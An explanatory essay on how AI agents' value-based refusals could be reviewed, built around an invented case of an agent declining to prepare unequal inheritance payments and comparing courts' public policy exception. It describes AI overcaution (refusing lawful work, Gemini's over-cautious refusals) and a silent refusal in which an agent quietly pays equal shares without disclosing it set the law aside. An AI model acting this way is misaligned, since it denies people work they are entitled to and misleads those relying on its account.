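# How AI refusals based on fundamental values can be reviewed and contested

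## What a value-based refusal is and why its review matters

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out tasks for someone, such as reading files, drafting letters and preparing payments. It usually does what the user asks, but it sometimes declines for moral reasons. A value-based refusal is an AI system's decision not to do a task because the task, or its result, conflicts with a value that the system treats as fundamental. The task may be lawful or even required by law.

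Courts occasionally do something similar when a judge who has to apply another country's law finds it intolerable and declines to apply it. The judge gives reasons, outsiders can usually read them, and the losing side can appeal. But a person whose AI agent declines a task may get a sentence or two of explanation, or none, and often has nowhere to take a complaint. Anyone setting up a review of such refusals must first decide which refusals it should cover, and an invented case makes that easier.

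### An inheritance that an agent will not pay out

A man from country A dies, leaving a son, two daughters and 900,000 euros in country B. Country B's choice-of-law rules, which determine which country's law governs an estate with foreign connections, point to the inheritance law of A. Under that law a son takes twice a daughter's share, so the son gets 450,000 euros and each daughter gets 225,000. If the three shared equally, each would get 300,000.

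The executor uses an AI agent for the estate's paperwork and asks it to prepare the three payments. The agent declines because A's law discriminates by sex.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model learns when to refuse during post-training, the stage that follows its general training on text. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in this stage. The developer (the company that trains the model and sets its basic rules) first trains the model on pairs of instructions and answers, and some of those answers are refusals. Then people or other models pick the better of two answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they picked. Both steps can teach the model values, sometimes ones that nobody has written down. In a 2022 project that the paper describes, annotators chose the more helpful and less harmful answer at each turn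 of a conversation, without a clear list of what counted as harm. Most developers keep these training sets private, so outsiders can rarely trace a refusal back to the examples behind it. A model that has learned from many refusals to help with sex discrimination may well also refuse to help with an inheritance statute that treats sons and daughters differently, even though no programmer wrote a rule about this and perhaps nobody intended it.

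Developers also publish behaviour specifications, which are documents saying how their models should act and when they should refuse. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most of them are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, then those of the operator (the business or body that builds a service on the model), then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can displace them. OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer".

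The inheritance refusal would probably be hard to justify under this document. OpenAI's list of severe harms includes genocide, torture, forced labour and persecution, but not unequal inheritance shares. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and asking the user to justify the business ethically first counts as a violation. OpenAI explains that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The specification still leaves room for argument, because it also calls human rights paramount to OpenAI's mission, and a defender of the refusal could cite that.

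Even a clear specification would settle only what the model should have done. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not fully match its specification. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules or accidentally teach the model something that contradicts them. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons can behave differently in new ones.

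In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator refused to draw a "white couple" while drawing couples of other races. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the episode. Google had wanted more variety in the pictures, but said the model had become far more cautious than intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. The requests were lawful and many people share the value behind the tuning, yet Google itself regarded the refusals as a mistake.

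### Four other reasons why a task does not get done

A **safety filter** is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them, regardless of what the model itself would have said. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that filters such as Meta's Llama Guard sort content into hazard categories with legal roots, including violent crime and defamation. When a filter blocks a request, the user may not get even a sentence in reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and 2% of the responses were technical errors showing that a filter had blocked the request. They call this a maximally bare refusal. Because they tested only harmful requests, the 2% figure is weak evidence of how often a filter would block an executor's request.

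An **operator's restriction** comes from the instructions an operator gives the model before the user types anything. For example, a company that sells estate software might limit its agent to drafting letters. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude to set such restrictions and expects those that restrict their users too much to lose customers to competitors. This offers little protection to people who did not choose the service, such as an estate's heirs.

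A refusal can also rest on a **legal ban**. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out legal ones, which they call law-following AI. They contrast this with value-alignment, where the agent works within ethical limits that the developer has usually chosen. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the argument that law has a small set of authoritative sources and settled procedures for resolving disputes about its meaning, while morality has neither. If an agent refuses to make a payment because a statute forbids it, someone can look up the statute and, if need be, ask a court, but there is nothing comparable to look up if the agent refuses because the payment is unjust.

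Last, the agent may **lack the ability**. It may have no access to the bank, or no reliable text of A's inheritance law. Von Recum and colleagues separate these "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals, and note that earlier classifications focused on the second kind.

In the inheritance case the five would look like this:

| Kind | What happens to the executor's request | Who can change it |
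|---|---|---|
| Value-based refusal | The agent declines because A's law favours sons | The developer, by retraining or by changing its rules |
| Safety filter | A filter classes the file as discriminatory content and returns an error | Whoever runs the filter |
| Operator's restriction | The software company has told the agent never to prepare payments | The operator |
| Legal ban | A court in B has frozen the estate | The court |
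| Lack of ability | The agent has no access to the account | Whoever supplies the access |

The last column is the practical reason for sorting refusals. Complaining to the developer won't help someone whose estate is frozen, and the software company will not retrain the model in response to a complaint.

### Why the executor often cannot tell which it was

The executor sees only the final response. OpenAI acknowledges that users typically do not see the operator's instructions and may not know that any exist. Some of its models also reason in a hidden chain of thought before answering, which neither the operator nor the user can read, except perhaps in summary.

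The wording of a refusal is a poor guide to its cause. Li and colleagues sort refusals by the reason given: none, lack of ability, the model's own rules, or ethics. Two human coders agreed on every label in a test set of 100 exchanges, so the wording is easy to classify. But "I can't help with that" fits all five rows of the table. The ethics label covers two of those rows because it includes illegality along with harm and moral wrong, so a reviewer who counted ethics-based refusals would be mixing legal bans with value-based refusals. A separate problem is that the stated reason may not be the real one.

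Sometimes a model refuses without saying so. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how safety training leads models to refuse harmless requests, told its human evaluators to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user had asked for. An agent that refused this way in the inheritance case might prepare three payments of 300,000 euros without mentioning that it had set A's law aside, and a busy executor could easily sign them.

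### The public policy exception

The public policy exception, or *ordre public*, lets a court reject a repugnant foreign law. The forum, meaning the country or state whose court is deciding the case, normally applies whatever law its choice-of-law rules point to, even one its own parliament would never pass. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Article on the Public Policy Exception to Choice of Law* (2025), every system of private international law reserves the right to reject a foreign rule that deeply offends the forum's fundamental sense of justice and fairness. The classic American wording, which Simson (1974) quotes in *The Public Policy Doctrine in Choice of Law*, sets a high bar by requiring that the foreign law violate "some fundamental principle of justice" or something of similar weight. A court in B that used the exception would decline to apply A's inheritance law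 to this one estate, but the law would remain in force in A.

The public policy exception is attractive as a model for AI agents because of a dilemma that Kolt and colleagues describe. They ask whether AI systems should give effect to unjust laws. They think the answer is clearly no for laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they are much less sure about laws that merely reflect or deepen existing inequalities. They also warn that an AI system free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and in time erode the rule of law. They compare the problem to prosecutorial discretion and judicial review, and suggest more generally that legal institutions can serve as a blueprint for AI. The public policy exception seems a closer fit than either comparison, because it concerns a decision-maker who must apply another society's law and may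 decline only in rare cases, based on the forum's principles rather than personal conviction.

The comparison has limits because an executor's software, unlike a court, has no authority to decide who gets the money. If a court in B rejects A's rule, it divides the estate some other way, but when the agent refuses, the 900,000 euros stay where they are. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that two influential American restatements of the law frame the exception as a ground for turning the claim away, whereas the international consensus treats it as a ground for refusing the offending rule and continuing with the case. The agent's refusal resembles the American wording.

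The exception also makes it harder to tell a value-based refusal from a legal ban. It is part of B's law, so if B's courts would reject A's rule, B's law does not require paying out under it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether a law-following agent should act on its prediction of what a court would decide. An agent might decline because it predicts that B's courts would reject the rule, a prediction that a lawyer in B could check, or because it judges the rule morally wrong. The executor might receive the same message in either case.

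### Two errors, and who pays for them

The agent can go wrong by refusing a law it should apply (a wrongful refusal) or by giving effect to a law it should refuse (a wrongful compliance).

Suppose first that B's courts would apply A's rule, so the agent's refusal is a mistake. If the executor takes the refusal as good advice and divides the estate equally, the son loses 150,000 euros and each sister gains 75,000 to which she has no right. If the executor waits, all three heirs wait too. If the executor does the paperwork by hand, the refusal only adds some hours of work. The harm can also spread beyond one estate. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts that an AI system need not carry out every lawful request, but argues that it should not erode the legal predictability on which cooperation depends. One clerk who refuses does little to erode it, but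 a widely used model could refuse in thousands of estates at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change how every law-following agent in the country reads the law, and a developer that retrains its model has a similar reach without being a judge.

Suppose that B's courts would reject A's rule and divide the estate equally. An agent that prepares the payments as asked costs each daughter 75,000 euros. The total is again 150,000, but this error is much harder to notice. The executor is satisfied, the agent has refused nothing, and the daughters may never learn that there was a question to raise. If they do, they have to recover the money from their brother. Models can also err in this direction. Li and colleagues cite work by Pattison and colleagues (2026) on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or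 absurd.

An agent in doubt about a payment should refuse if the person affected can overcome the refusal, since a payment is hard to recover. An executor with a lawyer and enough time can usually do so. The case for refusing is much weaker where the agent is the only way to get the task done, for example because a public office has handed the work over to it. It fails entirely for a silent refusal, where the son loses his 150,000 euros without anyone having visibly refused anything.

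The loss doesn't fall mainly on the person talking to the agent in either version. In a court in B, the son and the daughters would be parties, with a right to be heard before the judge decided. Here only the executor sees the refusal, so if review starts only when the user complains, the people whose money is at stake may never be heard. Such a review will also miss every wrongful compliance, because a user who got what they asked for has no reason to complain.

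## How courts explain, publish and review public policy rulings

A court answers several questions before it rejects a foreign law, and the losing side can dispute each answer on appeal. Under the public policy exception, a court may also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that offends the basic principles of its own legal order. Some of the best-documented recent disputes concern foreign judgments, and they show in detail how higher courts review a refusal.

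### From the foreign law to a decision

In June 2025 Japan's Nagoya High Court ruled on the divorce of a Bangladeshi Muslim couple who were permanent residents of the country. The husband relied on *ila*, an oath to abstain from sex with his wife. The blog Conflict of Laws summarises the ruling, which follows the usual order of questions.

A court first finds the applicable law. Here that was Bangladeshi law, and the judges held that under it such an oath ends the marriage if the couple have no sex for four months. The court then works out what result that law gives in the case. The husband had declared the oath in his court papers and four months had passed, so the marriage was over under Bangladeshi law.

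The court tests the result against the forum's basic principles only after that. The High Court stressed that it assesses the consequence of applying a foreign rule to the parties, not the rule in the abstract. The couple had been living apart after disputes over property, money and alleged violence, and the marriage had reached a state that could reasonably lead to divorce anyway. The court therefore saw no breach of Japanese public policy. It would presumably have been less likely to accept the divorce if the husband had used the same oath to end a working marriage against his wife's will.

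The court also weighs how closely the case is tied to its own country, which has less reason to impose its principles on people whose lives are elsewhere. The wife argued that the family's life was in Japan and that the divorce would take effect there. The High Court answered that Japanese law requires both an offensive result and a close connection, so even a strong connection could not help her if the result was acceptable.

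If the foreign rule fails the test, the court needs a substitute rule because it still has to decide the case. It usually applies the forum's own law, or whatever is left of the foreign law without the offending part. The Nagoya court did not need a substitute, but the husband had asked for a divorce under Japanese law as an alternative. If the judges had rejected the oath, they would still have had to decide whether to grant a divorce.

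The wife lost both at first instance and on appeal, but the courts' reasoning changed. The first court called for restraint in applying the exception to spouses who share a religious and cultural background. She challenged that reasoning on appeal, and the High Court, according to the blog's summary, based its decision on the breakdown of the marriage instead.

### How offensive the foreign law must be

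The best-known American test comes from a case in which the court did apply the foreign law. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Loucks v. Standard Oil Co. of New York*, Standard Oil employees negligently killed Everett Loucks in Massachusetts. His family lived in New York, where the company was also based, and the administrators of his estate sued there under a Massachusetts statute that made employers liable for such deaths.

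In 1918 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, allowed the claim. He wrote that a New York court could refuse such a claim only if the foreign law violated a fundamental principle of justice, "some prevalent conception of good morals", or "some deep-rooted tradition of the common weal" (quoted in Simson). A statute that merely differed from New York's fell far short of this test.

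The American wording that requires courts to dismiss the whole claim grew out of this case. Coyle (2025), in *New Article on Public Policy Exception*, reports legal scholar Symeon Symeonides's view that this wording rests on a misinterpretation and that most American courts have tacitly rejected it. A proposed new restatement would replace it with more flexible wording.

Treaties use the word "manifestly" to set a high threshold for refusals based on public policy. Cordero-Moss's *Public policy as a limit to recognition and enforcement* examines the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which lets a court refuse a foreign judgment if enforcing it would be "manifestly incompatible" with its own state's public policy. Ten earlier Hague conventions, on matters from child support to trusts, contain similar exceptions. The EU's rules on judgments and on inheritance also require a manifest conflict.

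According to the convention's explanatory report, a court may not refuse to enforce a judgment on public policy grounds merely because it ignores one of the forum's mandatory rules. The rule must reflect a fundamental value that enforcement would manifestly violate. The violation must also be actual. Cordero-Moss gives the example of punitive damages, which some legal systems do not award. Courts that object to them in principle may still have to enforce a foreign award of punitive damages if the sum is proportionate. According to Cordero-Moss, even an infringement of the European Convention on Human Rights does not always meet the threshold.

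### The estate before a court in B

The same questions apply to the estate that the agent refused to pay out. A court in B would object to the son's double share, not to A's statute as such. If the man had left three sons, the statute would have divided the money equally, and the court would have had no reason to refuse to apply it.

Whether the unequal result is manifestly incompatible with B's public policy depends on B's law. In June 2022, as Conflict of Laws reports, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that public policy protects the compulsory share, the minimum that certain close relatives receive whatever the will provides. German courts can disregard a foreign inheritance law that in practice protects those relatives less well than German law does. But a child's compulsory share in Germany is half of what the child would have inherited without a will. Each daughter's share would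 be 150,000 euros, less than the 225,000 she already receives under A's law, so the ruling doesn't settle the daughters' case. They would have to rely instead on the principle that the law must treat men and women equally, and cite separate authority for it.

The case for refusing A's rule also depends on how closely the dispute is tied to B. It is much stronger if the daughters live in B and the father spent his last decades there than if the whole family lives in A and only a bank account is in B.

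If the court refuses the rule, it has to choose between applying B's inheritance law and keeping A's law without the preference for sons, and explain its choice. Both options give each child 300,000 euros here, but in other cases the results can differ. If the man's mother were also alive and A's law gave her a sixth, keeping the rest of A's law would leave 750,000 euros for the children, or 250,000 each. If B's law gave her nothing because the man had children, applying it would give each child 300,000.

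Whatever the court decides, its ruling divides the estate, so the executor knows whom to pay and the losing side knows how much it could gain from an appeal. The agent asked at most whether A's rule was offensive and then stopped. Because it applied no substitute rule, its refusal gives the heirs no division to accept or challenge.

The executor can try another agent, a little like a claimant who sues in a different state after a dismissal. Simson warned that claimants often had no real second chance, because the other state's courts might have no jurisdiction over the defendant. The executor may have no real second chance either if the other agent runs on the same model.

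### Real Madrid v Le Monde

In 2006 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article linking Real Madrid to the head of a doping ring in cycling. The club and a member of its medical team sued in Spain and won. MediaLaws' *Real Madrid Club de Fútbol* covers the Spanish stages, and Marchadier's *French Supreme Court Rules after Preliminary Ruling* (2025) covers the French stages. *Liberté d'expression* (2024), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports final totals of 390,000 euros for the club and 33,000 euros for the medical team member.

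| Court | Decision | What it meant for the money |
|---|---|---|
| Court of First Instance, Madrid | The article harmed the claimants' honour | 300,000 euros for the club and 30,000 for the employee |
| Provincial Court of Madrid | Upheld the judgment in substance | Award stays in place |
| Spanish Supreme Court, 2014 | Dismissed the appeal | Award becomes final |
| First-instance court, Paris | Declared the Spanish decisions enforceable after a summary check | The claimants can collect in France |
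| Paris Court of Appeal, 2020 | Refused enforcement because the sums would deter the press | The claimants can collect nothing in France |
| Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024 | Allowed refusal only for a manifest breach of press freedom, and only for the excess | Part of the award may be payable |
| Cour de cassation (France's highest civil court), 2025 | Quashed the Paris refusal on five grounds | A different panel in Paris must decide again |

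The Cour de cassation had paused the case in 2022 to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU Court) what the exception allowed. The EU's human rights agency (FRA) published extracts from the EU Court's answer in *CJEU Case C-633/22 / Judgment*. The French court could consider what the newspaper and the journalist could afford, how serious their wrong was and how much harm it did. But it had to accept the Spanish courts' findings on the wrong and the harm. It could not re-examine whether the journalist had acted responsibly, because courts in one EU state may not review the merits of a judgment from another.

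EAPIL's *Perspectives Contentieuses Internationales* (2025) mentions that an earlier dispute involving FC Barcelona had ended with an award twenty times lower. But the EU Court held that a gap between an award and the sums usual in the country of enforcement was not enough on its own to justify refusing enforcement.

*Libre circulación de resoluciones judiciales, prohibición de revisión en cuanto al fondo* (Massa, 2026) describes a more concrete test from Advocate General Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case. Under his test, damages against an individual are manifestly unreasonable if the person would have to work for years to pay them or if they amount to several dozen times the minimum wage. Damages against a company must threaten its economic foundations to be manifestly unreasonable.

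When the case came back to France in May 2025, the Cour de cassation agreed that a court may check whether foreign damages are proportionate and may consider the debtor's means, but it objected to how the Paris court had done so. Figures for the newspaper's net loss and cash did not show what the publisher could afford. The Paris judges also had no adequate figure for the journalist's means, though they could at least have used average pay in the profession. They had assessed the two debtors together, although a sum that a publisher can absorb may ruin an employee. They had also reopened questions that the Spanish courts had settled, for instance by giving weight to the fact that the article did not name the member of the medical team.

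The Cour de cassation objected to particular steps in the reasoning without saying that the refusal was wrong. The new panel may still refuse enforcement if it takes those steps properly.

If a French court finds the damages manifestly disproportionate, it should refuse only the disproportionate part. For example, if it concludes that France can tolerate no more than 100,000 euros of the club's original 300,000, it would enforce 100,000 and refuse 200,000. Marchadier (2024), in *CJEU Clarifies the Influence of Fundamental Rights*, criticises this as a break with the tradition that a court may accept or reject a foreign judgment but not rewrite it. The criticism is strong, because a French court that picks a new figure comes very close to reviewing the merits, which the EU Court forbids. But partial refusal lets the claimants keep part of the award and interferes less with the Spanish ruling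 than rejecting the award outright.

### How higher courts police the exception

Each country decides what its own public policy requires, which could let a national court refuse to enforce any foreign judgment it disliked. The EU Court addressed this problem mainly in *Krombach v Bamberski* (2000). André Bamberski wanted to enforce in Germany the damages that a French criminal court had awarded him over the death of his daughter. The defendant, Dieter Krombach, had not appeared in person, and the French court had refused to hear his lawyers.

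The EU Court said it would not define a state's public policy but would review the limits within which national courts could rely on it, according to the official summary on the legal portal Interlex. A national court could refuse to enforce a judgment only if enforcement would be "at variance to an unacceptable degree" with its own legal order, as quoted in a case note on *Krombach v Bamberski*.

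The European Court of Justice's *Dieter Krombach and André Bamberski* (2000) then applied this to two possible reasons for refusing. The German court could take into account that the French court had not let the lawyers speak. But it could not find a breach of public policy on the ground alone that the French court had claimed jurisdiction because of the victim's nationality.

Marchadier doubts that the EU Court still checks only the limits of public policy and leaves its content to national courts. By telling those courts which fundamental rights their public policy must include, the EU Court now partly defines the content too. A review of AI refusals could run the same risk, because a body appointed only to check the limits of a refusal may end up deciding which values can justify one.

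In *Trade Agency v Seramico* (2012), Seramico had won by default in England, and the judgment gave no reasons and contained no assessment of the claim. When Seramico tried to enforce it in Latvia, Trade Agency objected. The EU Court held that a court may refuse to enforce such a judgment only if the proceedings as a whole show that the lack of reasons leaves the defendant unable to appeal effectively, and is therefore a manifest and disproportionate breach of the right to a fair trial. If the defendant can find out the basis of the claim from the court papers and still challenge the result, the judgment may be enforced.

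In *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the argument to private tribunals. The Belgian club Seraing had sold an investment company a share in the future transfer value of its players, which is prohibited by the rules of FIFA, world football's governing body. FIFA fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering players for four registration periods. Under FIFA's rules, the club had to appeal to FIFA's own appeal committee and then to a sports arbitration court in Switzerland, and it was largely kept out of the ordinary courts. Belgian law treated the arbitrators' award as final.

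The EU Court objected to that finality. Because clubs and players do not really choose this kind of arbitration, they must be able to have a court in an EU member state check the award against EU public policy. The check can be limited, and the judges need not establish the facts afresh, but they must be able to review how the arbitrators interpreted the law and applied it to those facts. They must also be able to act on what they find and grant temporary protection while the case is pending.

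This judgment is about sport and does not bind AI developers, but it is the closest court ruling to the situation of a developer that hears complaints about its own models' refusals. The son and daughters in the inheritance case would have no more say in who hears their complaint than Seraing had in choosing its tribunal.

### Six things that review supplies

These cases yield a checklist against which to judge any review of value-based refusals.

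1. **A party entitled to appeal.** Someone who loses by the decision must be able to challenge it, as the wife in Nagoya did. In the inheritance case that means the heirs as well as the executor.
2. **A record.** The Cour de cassation could see which figures the Paris judges had used for the newspaper's means, and which Spanish findings they had reopened, because the judgments were there to compare.
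3. **Reasons.** A bare result gives the loser nothing to attack, which is why a missing explanation could count against the English judgment in *Seramico*.
4. **An independent reviewer.** The body that made the first decision should not have the last word on it. Even when the Cour de cassation sent the *Le Monde* case back to Paris, it sent it to different judges.
5. **A remedy.** The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Seraing* that national courts cannot stop at finding a conflict with public policy, because the conflict could then simply continue. A remedy for the heirs would have to get the estate paid out.
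6. **A ruling that guides later cases.** The EU Court's answer in the *Le Monde* case also binds other national courts that face a similar problem, so its effect goes well beyond one newspaper.

The items depend on each other. Someone appealing a decision given without reasons mostly has to guess why it was made, and an independent reviewer who has no record has to rely on whatever the first decision-maker chooses to supply.

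### Where courts fall short

Courts do not always meet this standard themselves. In 2026 a court in Piraeus, Greece, defended the right to appeal by refusing to enforce a Panamanian judgment over a ship, but few people can read the ruling. Conflict of Laws' *No Exequatur Granted for a Panamanian Judgment in Greece* (2026) explains that the losing company could appeal in Panama only if it deposited the full award plus costs, 44,397,715.97 US dollars, within ten days. The company did not pay and lost its appeal.

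The Greek court accepted that a deposit can discourage frivolous appeals, but objected that this one had no cap or exceptions and that the judge could not reduce it. The company would have had to comply with the judgment in full before its appeal could be heard. The court's careful reasoning would help other debtors in the same position, but the ruling is unreported, so they depend on a blog post to learn about it.

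EAPIL's *UK Third Party Costs Orders Enforceable in Greece* (2024) describes another unreported public policy ruling from Piraeus, this time by the appeal court, on a type of English costs order that Greek courts had never dealt with before. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) mentions a 2018 decision in the Greek town of Agrinio on whether an arbitration award payable in cryptocurrency offended public policy. That decision drew attention only when it was published in 2022, so for four years it could hardly guide anyone.

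Appeal courts can also be terse. In *Lough v. Ronald Press Company* (1925), the New York Court of Appeals affirmed the judgment with costs and gave no opinion. Two judges dissented, including Cardozo, so the case was evidently not so simple that it needed no explanation.

Court review can also be slow. When Massa's article appeared in March 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal had still not given its new ruling on *Le Monde*, more than nineteen years after the newspaper printed the story. An heir who needs the money for rent cannot wait as long as a football club can. A faster and cheaper review of AI refusals could be better than court review in this respect, even if it were worse in others.

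Higher courts also defer. The Cour de cassation reviews only errors of law, and Marchadier suggests that it may in future check little more than whether the lower court gave sufficient reasons for the figure it chose. In arbitration cases, Cordero-Moss finds that some courts accept the arbitrators' own view of whether public policy was respected, while others decide the question afresh. The Paris Court of Appeal deferred to the arbitrators in a 2004 competition case but examined the question itself in later corruption cases. Losing parties with equally good arguments can therefore get very different amounts of review.

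Publishing these rulings also has a drawback, because other states read them. Simson describes how Texas courts refused on public policy grounds to recognise certain Arizona mortgages, and how Arizona's highest court responded in 1928 that it need not respect the equivalent Texas rule either. The Texas rulings were meant to protect that state's principles, but they made each state's courts less willing to apply the other's law.

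The most awkward objection is that the reasons judges give may not be their real ones. In an influential 1956 study discussed by Simson, the American law professors Paulsen and Sovern argued that courts mostly used "public policy" to escape their own choice-of-law rules. In most of the cases they studied, the court's own jurisdiction had an important connection with the dispute. On this view, the judges wanted to apply local law because the case was really local, and condemning the foreign law was a convenient way to do so.

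Simson thought this went too far, since a local connection does not prove that the stated objection was insincere. In one Iowa case, a man sued someone for breaking up a marriage. Everything had happened in Minnesota, which allowed such claims, and the only link to Iowa was that the defendant now lived there. The Iowa court dismissed the suit, and its dislike of the Minnesota rule seems the only plausible explanation. Simson also suspected that judges had a simpler bias towards their own state's law.

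So a court's stated reason is not always faithful, meaning that it may not be the reason that caused the refusal. It is still useful to the losing side. The Cour de cassation could quash the Paris judges' decision based on their written reasons, without knowing what had privately moved them.

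## Giving reasons that can be challenged

A court may be unable to tell whether a decision was lawful if the decision came without reasons. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Clay v. United States* (1971). The boxer Muhammad Ali, born Cassius Clay, wanted an exemption from military service as a conscientious objector.

To qualify as a conscientious objector, Ali had to oppose war in any form, base that opposition on religious training and belief, and be sincere. A hearing officer believed him and recommended the exemption. The Justice Department still advised the draft appeal board to reject his claim, suggesting in a letter that he failed all three tests. The board rejected the claim without giving reasons. Ali then refused to join the army, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

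By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government had given up two of its three grounds. It accepted that Ali's beliefs were religious and no longer questioned his sincerity, but it still argued that he objected only to some wars. The judges did not decide whether that was true. They reversed the conviction because the board might have relied on one of the abandoned grounds, and there was "absolutely no way of knowing" whether it had. If the board had relied on the remaining ground, saying so in its decision could have saved the government's case.

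The executor in the inheritance case is worse off than Ali in two ways. The Justice Department's letter at least listed the possible grounds, whereas "I can't help with that" gives none. Uncertainty about the grounds also helped Ali, because the government had to justify his conviction, but when an agent's grounds are unclear, the heirs don't get paid.

### What the statement should contain

A usable statement first says that the agent refused and which part of the task it refused. This needs stating because, as Li and colleagues note, models often do something different from what they announce. A model may announce a refusal and then supply the content anyway, or announce that it will comply and then not supply it. The executor needs to know whether the three payments exist and whether they are the ones requested.

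The statement should then specify whether the refusal came from the model, a filter, the operator or the law. The model often cannot supply this information. A filter that blocks an answer works outside the model, so the software that runs both has to add the source to the statement.

The statement has to name the value specifically enough for someone to dispute it. "Ethical concerns" is too vague, but a lawyer can argue about whether equal treatment of sons and daughters overrides A's law in this estate. The statement should also cite the passage in the developer's behaviour specification that mentions the value, or tell the heirs if there is none.

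The statement should also identify what in the case triggered the refusal, which here is the daughters' smaller shares, stated in euros. Like the Nagoya High Court, the agent should look at the result for the people involved, since a reader can't tell from "A's discriminatory inheritance law" who loses what.

The executor also needs to know what would change the agent's answer, such as a ruling from a court in B. A reviewer can use this information to test the agent by supplying such a ruling and seeing whether the agent then prepares the payments.

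The last item is an address for appeals, with a deadline and a list of who may appeal. EU law already requires online platforms to state their reasons when they remove a user's post. An operator that can provide only two of these items should start with the source and the address, because neither depends on the model explaining its refusal correctly.

### The reasons that models give now

In a study from August 2026, Li and colleagues counted the reasons. They used 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. They collected 3,200 responses from 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Qwen family.

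The coders first judged whether each response did the task fully, partly or not at all, based on its content and not on what it said it would do. They then gave each refusal one of four labels for its reason. The "policy" and "ethics" labels differ in where the model places responsibility. For example, "my guidelines don't allow this" is policy, while "this would hurt someone" is ethics. Finally, they recorded features of the wording, such as apologies, hedges and offers of alternatives.

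GPT-5.5 then applied this coding to the full set. On 77 refusals that people had also labelled, it assigned the same reason 72 times. It refused to classify 0.5% of the responses.

The models completed the task in 17% of cases, partly completed it in 4%, and refused in 77%. A filter blocked the other 2%. The middle column below has each reason restated for the inheritance case.

| Reason given | What the executor might read | Share of refusals |
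|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "These payments would discriminate against the daughters" | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that" | 23% |
| The model's own rules | "My guidelines don't allow this" | 6% |
| Lack of ability | "I can't access the account" | 1% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. Two Llama 3.1 models gave no reason in 68% and 77% of theirs. These three models were older than most of the others, and Li and colleagues suspect that their safety training was cruder. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before it answered halved its share of refusals without a reason, from 18% to 9%, but the researchers found no such pattern across the other models they tested with and without reasoning.

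The 70% figure is less encouraging than it looks, because even "that would be harmful" received the ethics label, and it gives an appellant very little to challenge. The coders had no label for telling the user where to complain. They had one for hedges, but no model used any. Certainty is fine when someone asks for help with a violent crime. But a court that applies a "manifestly incompatible" test has to consider how clear the conflict is, and if an agent words every refusal with the same confidence, a reviewer can't tell from the wording which ones were close.

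None of these harmful prompts was a dispute over foreign law, so the percentages may not apply to executors. In the study, models refused 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, a category that covers legal, financial and medical questions and is the closest to an executor's request. If the refusal rate varies this much by subject, the mix of reasons could too. A count based on lawful but morally contested requests would be far more useful for designing a review.

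### What OpenAI promises to explain

OpenAI wants people to have "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, and provides this mainly by publishing its specification. It promises further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for example through its own hidden instructions or because of local law, especially where fundamental human rights could be at stake. If country A required ChatGPT to present the country's inheritance law without criticism, users should be able to find that out.

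This promise is about general rules, so the heirs would not learn from it whether a particular rule caused a particular refusal. It also covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages operators to follow the same principle but does not require it, and notes that users can always go to ChatGPT for a transparent experience.

The examples in the October 2025 version are more helpful than the promise. In one, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. In the approved answer, the model explains that it can't include racial exclusions because they are discriminatory, then drafts the rest of the advertisement. The user learns from one sentence what the model is refusing, which value it is applying and what in the request triggered the refusal. If the user wants to exclude parents instead, OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

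OpenAI approves of a bare refusal when the user has malicious intent. In its example, a user asks how to grow a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger amount, and the model should say only that it can't help. OpenAI counts the same reply as a violation when a user asks for a paragraph criticising conversion therapy. An executor doing ordinary paperwork is much closer to the second user, so a bare refusal in the inheritance case would be hard to defend based on OpenAI's examples.

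Two other rules make it harder to say where a refusal came from. By default the model keeps the operator's instructions confidential and avoids confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist, though OpenAI qualifies this for instructions that materially change the answer. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual but doesn't show it to customers. Operators have a fair interest in protecting their instructions from competitors, but the executor only needs to know that the software company has switched off payments. An operator can authorise the model to disclose that, and a review scheme should require operators to do so.

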